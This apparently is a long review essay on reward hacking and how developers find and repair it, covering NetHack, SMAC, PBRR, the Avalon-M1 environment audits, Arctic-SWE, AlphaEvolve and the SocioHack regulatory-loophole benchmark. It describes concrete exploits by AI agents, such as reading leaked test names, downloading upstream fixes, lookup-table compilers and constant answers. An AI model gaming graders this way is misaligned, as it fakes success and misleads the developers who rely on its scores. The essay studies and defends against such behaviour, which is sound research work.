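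An agent in the dungeon game NetHack was trained to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. It was credited with finding the Oracle in 40 percent of its games, where earlier methods had often failed. When the researchers analysed the recordings, they saw that the agent never left the first level. As Dharna and colleagues recount, it hunted for a yellow mold and ate it, which made it hallucinate, so that every monster kept changing its appearance. Eventually a monster next to it looked like the Oracle, and the reward program counted this as success. Earlier algorithms had trained on the same task without discovering the exploit. The researchers suspected that theirs found it because it explored the game more deeply.

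SMAC had another flaw that watching would probably not have revealed. *SMACv2* (2022) exposed it by deliberately training a policy that could see only how much time had passed. In many scenarios, this policy still won a fair share of battles, because the battles varied so little that it could follow a fixed schedule. To a viewer, units that follow a good schedule can look much like units that react to what they see. By then, researchers had been improving their scores on SMAC for years and were close to perfect results. The paper introduced a new version of the benchmark that generates its scenarios afresh, so that a fixed schedule no longer works. The test did not prove that earlier agents had ignored the enemy, but it showed that a high score on SMAC could not rule this out.

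### What a collection of anecdotes leaves out

*AI Finds A Way* contains 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new first-hand accounts, about the work of more than 100 researchers. The anecdotes show how exploits arise and include details that researchers might otherwise never have published. But the collection can only include exploits that somebody noticed.

The share of exploits that developers catch is

caught / (caught + missed)

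The collection includes some of the exploits that researchers caught and none that they missed, so it would look the same whether they caught 90 percent of exploits or 5 percent. An exploit also had to make a good story to be included. A soldier that deserts makes a funnier story than a policy that relies slightly too much on the clock, so the exploits in the collection are probably more conspicuous than exploits in general.

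In one anecdote, an image program had to turn aerial photographs into maps and then turn the maps back into the original photographs. It encoded the details of each photograph in the map as a pattern too faint to see. The restored photographs revealed this because they showed details that weren't visible in the map, such as black dots on a white roof where the map had only plain grey. Other exploits may not leave such a clue in the program's output.

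Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. Their varied cases are good evidence that exploits can appear in almost any kind of training, but little evidence of how often exploits appear, because there is no count of the training runs in which nothing odd happened. To estimate what share of exploits developers catch, researchers could plant known flaws in a set of environments and count how many of the resulting exploits developers find with their usual checks. They could also inspect a random sample of high-scoring policies much more thoroughly than usual.

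### Repairing a reward by comparing attempts

In SMAC and hide-and-seek, people had to work out how the agents were earning their reward and then make the fix by hand. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) proposed a way to automate much of this work. The method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), needs a person who can tell which of two attempts at a task is better, but that person doesn't have to explain the choice or know how to edit a reward.

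PBRR keeps the designer's reward, the proxy, and adds a correction g:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g

The correction is a neural network that gives a value to each transition, meaning a situation, the action taken in it and the situation that follows. It starts at zero, and PBRR then repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
2. Record attempts by this policy and by a reference policy, for example one that imitates a few human demonstrations.
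3. Pair the attempts, one from each policy, and ask the person which is better.
4. Adjust g to fit all the answers so far.

A newly trained policy tends to exploit any behavior that the reward still overvalues. The reference policy is useful for comparison because it was not trained on that reward and so usually does not exploit these errors, even if it performs the task poorly. In further tests, PBRR matched or beat the alternatives even with a randomly initialized reference policy.

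To compare rewards with the person's answers, PBRR uses a standard formula. If R_A and R_B are the total rewards of attempts A and B, then

P(person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B)))

Suppose a team in SMAC earns 30 by letting shields regrow, and a reference team earns 20 by winning the battle. The formula predicts with more than 99.99 percent confidence that a person will prefer the first team. If the person prefers the second, g has to change. The change could raise the reward for the win or lower the reward for the shield cycle, and this preference alone doesn't determine which is right.

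PBRR favours lowering the reward. It adjusts g to minimize the errors in predicting the person's answers plus two penalties. The first applies to any correction of a pair that the proxy already ranked correctly. The second applies to corrections of the preferred attempt in a pair that the proxy ranked wrongly. Lowering the reward of the rejected attempt in such a pair carries neither penalty, so in the example the shield cycle loses reward and the win keeps its 20.

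Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose this design because most known reward hacking comes from rewards that are too high somewhere. Designers misjudge how small rewards add up, as in the boat race, or fail to foresee a bug. Raising the preferred attempt's reward would also be risky, since a mediocre reference policy does many things badly. When the researchers removed the two penalties, the repaired reward began to overvalue the reference policy's mistakes, and performance got worse and less stable.

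PBRR tends to lower rewards rather than raise them, but the penalties shrink each round, so it can eventually raise rewards that the proxy set too low. This was necessary in one test, a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes, where the proxy put so much weight on cost that it penalized the best treatment for the patient.

The other three tests simulated pandemic lockdowns, motorway traffic and watering tomatoes in a small garden. All four used proxies known to cause reward hacking. In the traffic task, the proxy rewarded a high average speed, and self-driving cars learned to block the slip road so that other vehicles could not join the motorway. The researchers compared PBRR with several methods, including one that learned a reward from scratch from people's preferences. After two corrections, PBRR was well ahead of every alternative in three tasks and level with the from-scratch method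 in traffic. By the end of the tests, no method had beaten it in any task. Learning from scratch could sometimes catch up with enough preference data, but its results rose and fell from round to round, so a developer who could not measure the true objective would not have known when to stop.

These results are averages of only three training runs, and a program, rather than people, generated the answers from the true reward, with some random error. The program therefore took account of everything that mattered in each attempt, whereas a person comparing two recordings of SMAC might well prefer a team that was only following the clock. Longer training on the repaired reward gave equal or better results in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but in the insulin task, training for longer than PBRR had done during the repair eventually made the treatment worse.

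## The repair of 147 training environments during one training run

The SMAC and hide-and-seek teams repaired their environments one at a time, after watching agents play. Developers of language models often train on many environments at once and can watch only a tiny part of what happens. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe how they audited and repaired a collection of 147 environments while a model was training in it.

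The company General Reasoning trained its model, Avalon-M1-Mini, to work as a small organisation. One copy acts as chief executive, hires up to eight other copies and divides the work among them. All share one reward. The tasks ranged from writing software and proving theorems to trading in simulated markets. The team had built most of the environments itself and took the rest from public releases, nearly all of which caused problems.

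### An audit every few days

The team audited the environments before training began. During the run it audited them again every one to three days, and each round covered between 10,000 and 100,000 rollouts. It extracted a record of every rollout, including the tool results, rewards and errors, and ran four kinds of checks:

- **Rules that every rollout should obey.** An attempt should have only one final result, for example, and every reward should be a finite number.
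- **Breakdowns.** The team measured how many rollouts it lost to technical errors.
- **Known signs of cheating.** These included commands that read the grader's files, downloads from code-hosting sites, and feedback that resembled the reference answer.
- **Suspicious scores.** A large group of rollouts with exactly the same score usually meant that the agents had found one answer that paid everywhere. The team also rebuilt the work from the three best rollouts in each environment and checked what it actually did.

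Looking at the best rollouts uses the optimizer's search to find exploits. An exploit that scores higher than honest work should appear among them, whereas a random sample might contain only ordinary attempts. An exploit that scores moderately well and matches no known sign of cheating could escape all four checks.

The team confirmed each finding in the raw logs before acting on it. Over the run it merged 305 fixes into 114 environment repositories, the collections of files that make up the environments. The main kinds of flaw were these:

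| Flaw | What the team saw | Usual repair | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked reference answers | Feedback or error messages contained the answer, the marking scheme or the names of hidden tests | Report only correctness, scores and counts | 60 |
| Solutions left within reach | The agent could find the solution in project files or online | Remove the solution and restrict access | 14 |
| Delegated work | A program meant to be written from scratch passed the job to existing software | Check the program when it is built | 15 |
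| Constant answers | One fixed response earned much of the score | Give no credit for what guessing would earn | 16 |
| Lookup tables | A program stored the answers to public test cases | Use new test cases | 2 |
| Badly designed rewards | Making more tool calls earned more, or losing paid as well as winning | Reward only the final result and compare with passive play | 11 |
| Wrong grading or broken tasks | The reference was wrong, or nobody could pass the task | Correct or drop the task | 34 |
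| Crashes and timeouts | Technical failures ended the rollout | Set explicit limits and recover from failures | 49 |

Some environments appear in several rows. The numbers count environments the team repaired, so they don't measure how often the model used each flaw.

Zarov and colleagues concluded that the policy is "the most thorough auditor", because many classes of flaw first appeared in rollouts rather than in code review. They don't say which classes these were or how long they spent on the review. At least one flaw would also have been visible in rollouts from an untrained agent. In SWE-rebench V2, a public collection of software-repair tasks, every failed submission returned the name of each hidden test and whether the submission had passed it, so anyone who read a single failed rollout could have seen the problem.

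Other flaws took a search to find. In one environment, the organisation had to write a graphics driver, and part of the test was whether the driver would compile small graphics programs. In 93 percent of the visible compilation cases, the correct result was a failure to compile. The three best rollouts scored between 0.71 and 0.76, and about 80 percent of each score came from a driver that rejected every program. The best driver that did not exploit this flaw scored 0.37.

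For tests with valid and invalid cases, one repair was to use a measure called Youden's J:

J = (share of valid cases accepted) + (share of invalid cases rejected) − 1

A program that rejects everything accepts no valid cases and rejects all the invalid ones, so it scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, however many cases are invalid. Random guessing also averages 0, and only a perfect program scores 1. A cryptography environment had instead multiplied the share of valid cases accepted by the share of invalid cases rejected. Under that formula a constant answer still scores 0, but a coin flip earns 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter of the credit. The team simulated a guesser and calculated that it would score about 12,200, eight times as much as a partial version of the real program. Developers can test such trivial policies with little effort before any training, and Zarov and colleagues recommend doing so for every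 environment.

Crashes and broken tasks need other checks because they produce false fails, which don't show up as high scores. Zarov and colleagues warn that if an environment records a technical failure as a score of zero, training treats the failure as a bad attempt. If ambitious programs crashed the grader more often than simple ones, the model would learn to avoid writing ambitious ones.

### When one repair sends the model elsewhere

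In many software tasks, the model must fix a bug in an old version of a real project. The project's programmers have since fixed the bug, and some environments included the project's full history, which contained their solution. The Avalon-M1 team removed everything later than the task's starting point.

In one audit after this repair, 24 of 66 rollouts in an environment called OpenSWE fetched the project or its fix from the internet. They averaged a score of 0.58, while the other 42 averaged 0.05. The total reward was therefore

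24 × 0.58 + 42 × 0.05 ≈ 13.9 + 2.1 = 16.0

so about 87 percent of it came from rollouts that had fetched the project or its fix. The training method compares attempts at the same task and reinforces those that did better than the group's average. With rewards like these, it would mostly have taught the model to download.

Zarov and colleagues write that closing one route often "displaced the hack rather than removing it". Their figures fit this description but can't establish it, because they report no count of downloads before the repair, and the model may have been using both routes all along. A controlled experiment by Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, provides better evidence. They trained a model on programming problems whose grader had three known weaknesses. When they blocked some of these, the model switched to whatever still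 earned reward. When they replaced the flawed reward with one based on complete tests, visible hacking subsided, but it returned quickly once they restored the flawed reward.

A model can learn to use a shortcut in almost every rollout within one training run. An experiment in *Arctic-SWE* (2026) left the project history open to a model with 9 billion parameters. The model looked beyond the version it had been given in about 5 percent of rollouts at step 10 of training, and in 99 percent by step 200. This raised the average reward by 0.30, where a solved task earned 1. According to the paper, tightening the environment can correct an inflated test score, but a policy that has learned to look up answers has to be retrained. Repairing an environment halfway through a run therefore doesn't undo the model's training on the old reward. Zarov and colleagues don't report how much of the earlier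 reward hacking persisted in their model.

New forms of reward hacking can also appear late in training. Before training the coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next, its developers removed the links to later versions of each project. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), many new forms still emerged in later stages, as agents tried to reconnect to the online project or download its history.

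According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's developers tried to find exploits in advance by giving a separate "hack agent" examples of earlier ones and telling it to look for more. It found many that the developers had not seen in training. They repeatedly repaired the environments and reran the agent until it could find no exploit in any of them. They still expected the model to discover shortcuts during training, so they kept auditing its rollouts and gave confirmed exploits no reward. The share of confirmed exploits stayed below 2 percent, but with about 25,000 rollouts in each training step, even 1 percent would be 250 per step. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes how another developer used detected exploits to improve its environments and blocking rules, but gives no rates.

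The Avalon-M1 team later trained on environments that Xiaomi had released and found the finished solution still in the project files of 519 of 2,698 coding tasks, about a fifth. This shows that developers who reuse an environment need to test the copy they have, even if its makers tested theirs thoroughly. It does not prove that the hack agent missed the leak, because the released tasks may have differed from those Xiaomi itself attacked and used.

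### Repairing the property

To counter displacement, Zarov and colleagues advise developers to "close the property, not the symptom". The symptom is the exploit someone has seen, and the property is what the developers need every honest solution to have, such as working out its answers itself. Enforcing the property should stop even exploits nobody has thought of yet, whereas blocking one exploit leaves the model free to violate the property in another way.

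Their clearest example is an environment in which the organisation had to write a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run. The test programs were public, and the agents had access to an existing compiler because they needed it for part of the job. One agent used that compiler to produce the correct outputs and stored them in a table. Its own "compiler" then only had to recognize each test program and look up the answer.

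The environment's designers had foreseen lookup tables, so after the normal test the grader ran a second one on copies of the programs with different names and spacing. But the agent's table ignored names and spacing, so it matched all 518 copies. The agent scored 1,247, more than four times the best honest score of 289.

The team then altered the programs more deeply, for instance by adding parentheses that don't change the result. After this change, 98.6 percent of the programs failed to match the table. If there were again 518 programs, about seven still matched. More importantly, this figure is for a table built before the change. An agent trained against the new alterations might learn to undo them, as the first agent had undone the changes of name and spacing.

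Zarov and colleagues think that using new programs for every test solves the problem completely. A table can hold only answers to programs that its maker has seen or can predict. If the grader generates programs from a large enough range of possibilities, the only practical way to score well is to write something that compiles them. In Jackson's terms, the designers had relied on a false assumption in E, that a program with the right outputs must be translating its input, and using new test programs makes that assumption very nearly true.

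The team took the same approach to delegated work. One organisation had to write a database server in Rust, but submitted a Rust program that only started a server written in Python. A runtime protection meant to prevent this had never switched on, and the grader had continued without it. The team now inspects each program's contents when it is built to check that it is written from scratch in the required language, so they don't have to guess which outside software an agent might call.

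A repair can also fail because nobody confirms that it took effect. The Arctic-SWE developers used a procedure to remove later versions from project histories, but it allowed each step to fail without stopping the run. In one run the whole repair was missing, and they noticed only after 240 training steps, when they checked whether any links to later versions remained. A record that the clean-up program had run would not have been enough, because it would not have shown whether the links were gone.

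Some properties are much harder to enforce, such as the requirement that a forecasting model have no information from after the date of its forecast. The Avalon-M1 team could remove later information from the environment, but not from the model, which had already been trained on a large amount of text. In a cricket betting environment, the model won 61.8 percent of its bets, while well-calibrated market odds implied 57.5 percent. Zarov and colleagues thought this was consistent with the model having memorized results. For a catastrophe insurance simulator, they changed the historical storms slightly so that the model could not identify the season.

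Strict checks can also cause problems. In 23 environments, the team had to fix faults such as protections that blocked honest programs or graders that hid results. It recommends measuring a new protection's effect in rollouts and making every block reversible. The Qwen developers used a simpler protection that blocks any command combining a link to the project with certain words for network access. They read rollouts and judged that reward hacking had effectively disappeared, but they give no counts. Their rule matches the form of a command, so it works only as long as agents don't find another way to make the same request.

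### How much an audit can miss

Zarov and colleagues report on their own repairs and don't estimate how many exploits they missed. They plan to release repaired versions of popular public environments, which would let others check part of the work. The run used only 30,509 of the more than 2.2 million tasks available, or about 1.4 percent. Its rollouts could reveal the many flaws that affect every task in an environment, but a flaw in a single task that was never attempted remains hidden.

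A stronger model might also have found more flaws. The team chose a base model it describes as "non-frontier", meaning less capable than the best available, partly because it considered such a model safer for studying groups of agents.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how much the share of hackable tasks depends on the model attacking them. He asked language models to write false fixes for 49 software-repair tasks, and counted a task as hackable if it accepted a fix that behaved differently from the correct one on at least one input. The hackable share was 22.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker and averaged 57.8 percent over three runs with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. Not all of the differences in behavior were serious. In the stronger model's runs, only 21.8 percent of tasks accepted a fix that differed on an input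 mentioned in the task's description.

Repeating an audit makes it possible to estimate what it missed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks in its three runs, and 35 different ones altogether. From Rajan's totals one can work out that 21 tasks turned up in all three runs, 8 in two and 6 in only one. Ecologists use counts like these to estimate how many species a survey has missed. With m runs, f₁ tasks found once and f₂ found twice, a common lower estimate is

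missed tasks ≈ ((m − 1) / m) × f₁² / (2 × f₂) = (2/3) × 36 / 16 = 1.5

A single run thus missed at least six of the 35 known tasks, while three runs together probably missed only a few that this attacker could find. The estimate does not cover tasks that only a better attacker could exploit. The Avalon-M1 team could apply the same method to exploits by having separate auditors examine the same rollouts, though this would not reveal exploits that none of them recognized.

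A model's behaviour before training is a poor guide to what it will find later. In *Arctic-SWE*, a 27-billion-parameter model solved 50 percent of test problems with the known leaks closed and 65 percent with them open, and 19 of its 39 successes in the open condition used a leak. A 9-billion-parameter model exploited the leaks much less often in the same kind of test, but a model of that size reached 99 percent when it trained with the project history open.

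Repairs need testing too. Rajan had a language model write new tests to block the false fixes, but 61.9 percent of those tests also rejected the correct fix. Another model, acting as judge, classified seven hackable tasks as repaired, but Rajan ran the tests on the correct and false fixes and found that only one was.

### Mathematicians who learned how to state their problems

The Avalon-M1 team generally knew what it wanted, such as a working compiler, and the search showed where the environment failed to require it. In research, people may start with a less definite goal. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that applies evolutionary search to computer programs. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months on problems they chose themselves.

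An AlphaEvolve user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function that scores each new program. Language models then propose changes, and the system builds on the programs that score well. The system can't alter the evaluation function but can exploit it. One mathematician reported that the system had created a new kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Another said that when a search seemed to be going well, it was often cheating.

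The researchers had given users an automatic critic that looked for known kinds of reward hacking before an experiment began. It caught many common kinds, but others emerged during the search. Users therefore often started with a short experiment, looked at what the system produced, changed the evaluation function and started again. They saved multi-day runs for later versions. Most users didn't read the programs, which could exceed 1,000 lines. They relied on score charts, pictures and the mathematical objects the programs constructed.

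In one exchange, a participant wanted to slice every edge of a figure with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces in higher dimensions) as possible. The search had stalled because the score did not show how close a failed attempt was. The participant suggested partial credit for slicing most of the edges, but noted that slicing 99 percent of them was a very different problem from slicing them all. A member of the AlphaEvolve team proposed a heavy penalty for each missed edge, to guide the search while still favouring complete solutions. As with the damage rewards in SMAC, a score that guides the search can also give it something other than the intended goal to maximize.

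Bäuerle and colleagues call this process "intentmaking" and argue that people often discover and refine their goals by experimenting with the system. Lutz and Mikulski similarly found that spacecraft engineers kept discovering requirements after launch, though a failed AlphaEvolve experiment does far less harm than a failure in space. The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that people learn how to specify goals they already have. The participant with the hyperplanes knew from the start that every edge mattered, but had to learn how to express this in a score. Another participant described learning "how you actually specify the objective".

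The study relies mainly on interviews, messages and records of use, and its authors include developers of AlphaEvolve. The study doesn't report how many experiments contained reward hacking or how many cases the users missed. The participants were experts working on problems whose answers a computer can often check, so they had a good chance of recognizing a false success. They also had no strict limit on computing costs, so they could run a flawed experiment to see what the search would exploit.

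## Simulated regulations repaired after each loophole

The Avalon-M1 team and the AlphaEvolve users could change a flawed specification and run the search again within days, but legislators can rarely fix a law that quickly. Since 1901, section 44(i) of the Australian Constitution has barred dual citizens from Parliament, but other countries decide who their citizens are, and some members held a second citizenship without knowing it. When this came out in 2017, the Deputy Prime Minister lost his seat. Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, estimate that the disruption to government lasted about 18 months.

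A law is a specification of how people should behave, and it can contain latent flaws such as loopholes, which let someone follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained language models to score highly under simulated regulations and added a new rule each time a model exploited a loophole. Their benchmark, SocioHack, tests whether the models find real flaws and whether repairing those flaws one at a time stops the models from finding more.

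### How SocioHack works

SocioHack contains 72 simulated rule systems. Liu and colleagues rebuilt 32 of them from real regulations that authorities had amended to close loopholes, in fields such as share trading, bankruptcy and airline tickets. The researchers removed those amendments and kept them as an answer key.

For another 20 systems, a language model wrote rules around a planted loophole and people checked the result. In a typical case, a hospital earns credit for discharging patients and so sends them home too early. The last 20 are the same systems moved to invented worlds, where the model can't rely on training data about real institutions. A hospital, for instance, becomes a "restoration sanctum".

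The model in training was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. It sees the regulation, its own role, the scoring rules and any rules added so far. In the airline environment it plays a traveller who earns one point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. The prompt asks for a high score and does not mention loopholes. Each round then has four steps:

1. The model writes six plans in ordinary prose.
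2. A second model, Google's Gemini-3-flash, acts as the simulator. It translates each plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences from a fixed description of how the institution responds, and adds up the points. A plan that breaks an added rule earns nothing.
3. Training makes plans with above-average reward more likely.
4. Gemini-3-flash writes a new rule against each successful exploit, and the model sees that rule from the next round on.

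A standard run had ten rounds, or 60 plans per environment. The model being trained never saw the list of actions or the description of their consequences, so it couldn't simply try out combinations.

The reward for a valid plan is

reward = eligibility + rank

Eligibility is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't. Rank runs from 0 to 1 and compares the plan's score with the other valid plans' scores in the same round. The top plan therefore receives 2 if it sets a record and 1.5 if it doesn't, however few points it scored. This keeps the model searching even after the added rules have closed the highest-scoring loopholes.

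The flaws under study are in the regulations, and the training reward works as Liu and colleagues intended. The trained model tests the regulations, much as the search for near-collisions tested ACAS X.

### What the search rediscovered

Liu and colleagues tested three other methods with the same limit of 60 plans. One-pass sampling produced all the plans at once, without access to any added rules. Iterated prompting gave the model the added rules but did not train it. In evolutionary prompting, a language model combined and altered the highest-scoring plans. The table gives the share of amendments, or of the fixes for planted loopholes, that at least one exploit matched. Precision is the share of exploits that matched a real amendment.

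| Method | Real amendments found | Precision | Planted, realistic setting | Planted, invented world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| One-pass sampling | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Evolutionary prompting | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Iterated prompting | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

RL did best on the real regulations, but its lead was modest. The percentages are consistent with ten amendments per environment, or 320 in all. If so, RL found 196 and one-pass sampling found 172, a difference of less than one per environment. Liu and colleagues give no margin of error for the percentages.

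Much of RL's total also came early. Its first exploit in each environment matched an average of 44.37 percent of the amendments, compared with 31.87 percent for iterated prompting. Both methods start from the same model, so training can't explain this gap where the first exploit appeared in the first round. The gap is larger than RL's final lead over one-pass sampling, and some of that lead may be luck. Four other models trained the same way found between 46 and 52 percent, less than Qwen3-30B-A3B found by one-pass sampling without training. The choice of model seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice of search method.

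One plan can match many amendments because it may combine several tricks. In the airline environment, a single plan matched nine of the ten. It recommended hidden-city ticketing, which means buying a cheaper ticket to somewhere beyond one's destination and leaving at the stopover. It also recommended taking only hand luggage, because checked bags go to the end of the ticket, and keeping frequent-flyer accounts off such bookings so that the airline would not notice. These are recognizable exploits. But the plan also matched an amendment on fuel surcharges because it included advice to compare surcharges between airlines, which many honest travellers do.

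RL had no such lead on planted loopholes. Liu and colleagues explain that each of these environments is built around one main flaw, so further training adds little once a method has found it. Another possible explanation is that the model remembered the real loopholes, which are public knowledge. It had probably read about hidden-city ticketing, for example, before the experiment. Every method still found more than half of the planted loopholes in the invented worlds, so the model wasn't only remembering. But RL had a clear lead only where memory could also help, so these results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

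Some evidence suggests that training taught a general skill. Liu and colleagues trained a model on the real regulations alone, then tested it on the environments with planted loopholes. Its best saved version found over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes than a model trained directly on those environments. Choosing the best version after seeing the test results makes this figure somewhat optimistic.

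The paper also reports that 12.8 percent of RL's distinct exploits on real regulations matched no amendment, and uses this share as a measure of novelty. Some of these exploits may be loopholes that no regulator has noticed, but others may be bad ideas. Liu and colleagues also count unmatched exploits against a method when they calculate its precision.

### How reliable are the simulator and the judge?

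Gemini-3-flash also decided whether an exploit matched an amendment. To check it, Liu and colleagues had two people label 100 pairs of an exploit and an amendment, with a third person settling disagreements. Gemini-3-flash agreed with the final label on 93 pairs. It had called exactly half of the pairs matches, so chance alone would have produced agreement on about 50. The usual measure of agreement beyond chance, Cohen's kappa, is

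κ = (0.93 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.86

This is high, particularly as the two people agreed with each other on only 83 pairs. Of the 50 pairs that Gemini-3-flash labeled as matches, three were wrong because the plan merely did what the amendment required, such as removing pre-ticked consent boxes. If the same share of all its matches is wrong, RL's precision is nearer 85 percent than 91. Gemini-3-flash also missed four real matches, including a drug company's plan to delay a competitor through settlements. An amendment counts as found when at least one exploit matches it, so such misses may have made the reported shares too low.

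The evidence for the simulator is weaker. Eight people checked whether it had translated 64 plans into reasonable actions, with two people judging each plan. They accepted 90 percent of the translations, but this includes 18 plans for which the simulator had found no relevant action. For the other 46 plans, both people accepted 34 of the translations, or 74 percent. The reviewers did not see the predicted consequences or the scores, so nobody checked those steps against human judgment.

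The model might also have learned to exploit the simulator's quirks instead of the regulations. Liu and colleagues tested this by showing the model pairs of plans and asking which the simulator would score higher. It was right 53.7 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, and tended to pick whichever plan came first. They took this as evidence that the exploits target the rules. But a policy can exploit a grader without being able to predict its scores, because training rewards whatever scored well. The CoastRunners agent, for example, exploited its game's scoring without being able to explain it.

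### Drug-patent reform in one run

One environment is based on the Hatch–Waxman Act of 1984, which governs how cheaper generic copies of a drug enter the American market. If the original manufacturer sues over a patent, the regulator must usually wait up to 30 months before approving the generic version. Manufacturers learned to obtain several of these delays in a row. In 2003, Congress limited them to one per generic application.

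Manufacturers also settled patent suits by paying generic competitors to stay off the market for a while. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled in *FTC v. Actavis* that such deals could violate competition law, although no federal statute bans them outright.

In SocioHack, Gemini-3-flash added rules after exploits. The first rule ended repeated 30-month delays, and the next ones limited what companies could gain from settlements. Later rules capped the number of lawsuits per drug and the total protection for reformulated versions, and restricted "product hopping", in which a company moves patients to a slightly altered drug before the generic arrives. Bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would limit patent lawsuits and prohibit product hopping, but neither had become law by 2026.

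The simplest explanation is that drug companies and optimizers both find the most profitable loopholes first. If so, the search went through the same sequence in one run that took the industry and the authorities decades. But the matching order is weak evidence. Two dated reforms would fall in the right order by chance half the time, and adding the pending reforms as a third group lowers that chance only to one in six. Liu and colleagues report this comparison for one environment and call the pattern a tendency, not a guarantee.

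Gemini-3-flash wrote the new rules, and its training text very probably covered both the 2003 law and the *Actavis* case. Given a plan for repeated delays, it could have reproduced the remedy that Congress had already chosen. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which produced the exploits, may have been trained on the same history. A regulation written after both models were trained would be a fairer test.

### A hundred rounds of repair

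To see whether the added rules would eventually stop the search, Liu and colleagues ran five environments for 100 rounds instead of ten.

| Environment | Exploits found | Rules added | Round with the best score | Pass rate in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
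| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

In most environments the best score came early, and in the airline environment it came in round 0, before any training. Later plans scored lower, but the number of different exploits kept growing. Many later plans reused the mechanism of an earlier exploit and described it in wording closer to that of the new rules. Liu and colleagues observed this particularly in the drug-patent and credit-card environments.

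They blame the way the rules were written, because many of the new rules banned the visible form of an exploit but left its mechanism alone. For example, if a rule limits a company to two lawsuits per drug, a company that profits from delay can register a slightly altered version as a separate drug and sue twice more. The Avalon-M1 team had run into the same problem and recommended enforcing the properties that every honest solution must have.

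Heavier penalties did little to stop this. The scoring rules deduct points for bad outcomes, such as 100 points when a social media platform suspends an account. Liu and colleagues multiplied all such deductions by factors from 0 to 20. The largest penalties delayed the first exploit, but the model still found most of the historical loopholes. This is probably because penalties apply only when the simulated institution objects, so a plan that complies with the regulation's wording and avoids suspension loses nothing, whether the deduction for suspension is 100 points or 2,000.

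Changes to the training method helped only slightly. Across three environments with ten amendments each, the undefended model found 70 percent of the amendments on average, or 21 of 30. The most effective change, which made the model's plans less varied, reduced this to 57 percent, or 17 of 30.

When Liu and colleagues asked the model whether the loopholes it had found were exploitative, it also flagged only 37 percent of them on average. It flagged them more reliably when a plan used openly legal or ethical language, and often missed exploits that depended on a vague procedure or on how several rules interacted. It frequently refused a blunt request to hack the system, but almost never refused to write a high-scoring plan that did the same thing.

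Jack Clark (2026), who co-wrote OpenAI's 2016 account of the boat race, called the benchmark results "totally unsurprising" in *Import AI 460* and described the tasks as tests of capability with a little moral ambiguity added. His objection is partly justified, because a model that is given a scoring rule and asked for points is doing what the prompt asks when it uses a loophole. SocioHack shows which loopholes a model can find when asked for points, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a model would look for them during ordinary work.

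### Does the contest ever settle?

Liu and colleagues conclude that regulators could use RL to test a rule before it takes effect. They also conclude that exploits and repairs form a continuing cycle, in which each new rule pushes the search towards a subtler loophole.

SocioHack provides only limited evidence that the contest between loopholes and repairs is endless, because it restricts the kind of repair allowed. The scoring rules and the institution's responses stay fixed throughout a run, so Gemini-3-flash can forbid conduct but can't change what earns points. In the boat race, this would be like banning one circular route after another while leaving the targets in place. Real legislators can both prohibit conduct and remove the incentive for it. For example, if a generic drug application can trigger only one 30-month delay, a second lawsuit no longer brings another.

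The reward scheme also contributes, because it favours the best valid plan in every round, even when that plan gains almost nothing. In a real market, a company would stop paying lawyers to find loopholes once the returns no longer covered their fees. So the falling scores could mean that the repairs were working, even though the number of exploits kept rising.

The added rules, as many as 58 by the last round, may have blocked honest plans along with exploits. In that round, every plan in four of the five environments failed, if passing means that a plan was valid under the rules then in force. Each of those plans would have earned a reward of zero, leaving the model nothing to learn from that round, though one round of six plans is too little to show that the search had stopped. None of the benchmark's measures counts honest plans that are wrongly failed, an error that was common among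 the model-written tests in Rajan's audit.

A rule written by experienced lawyers might have lasted longer, or it might have failed in the same way, since legislators often respond to a scandal by banning the particular scheme that caused it. Liu and colleagues tested neither human drafting nor monitoring after a rule takes effect, and they ask readers to interpret the failed defences narrowly. Their results support the claim that a model which repairs one exploit at a time can leave the underlying mechanism open for a hundred rounds, but they don't establish that better repairs would fail too.

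A simulation with simpler agents suggests that the kind of repair matters. Xufeng He (2026), in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, modelled markets of 80 firms that learn by trial and error how closely to approach a legal limit on risk. Firms copy profitable competitors, and the regulator responds in different ways:

| Regulation | Firms just inside the limit | Consumer harm (index) |
|---|---|---|
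| Vague rule, never changed | 36.7% | 0.175 |
| Precise rule, never changed | 41.1% | 0.202 |
| Precise rule, updated after harm or crowding near the limit | 40.9% | 0.194 |
| The same, with random variation in audits and checks on actual harm | 38.0% | 0.177 |

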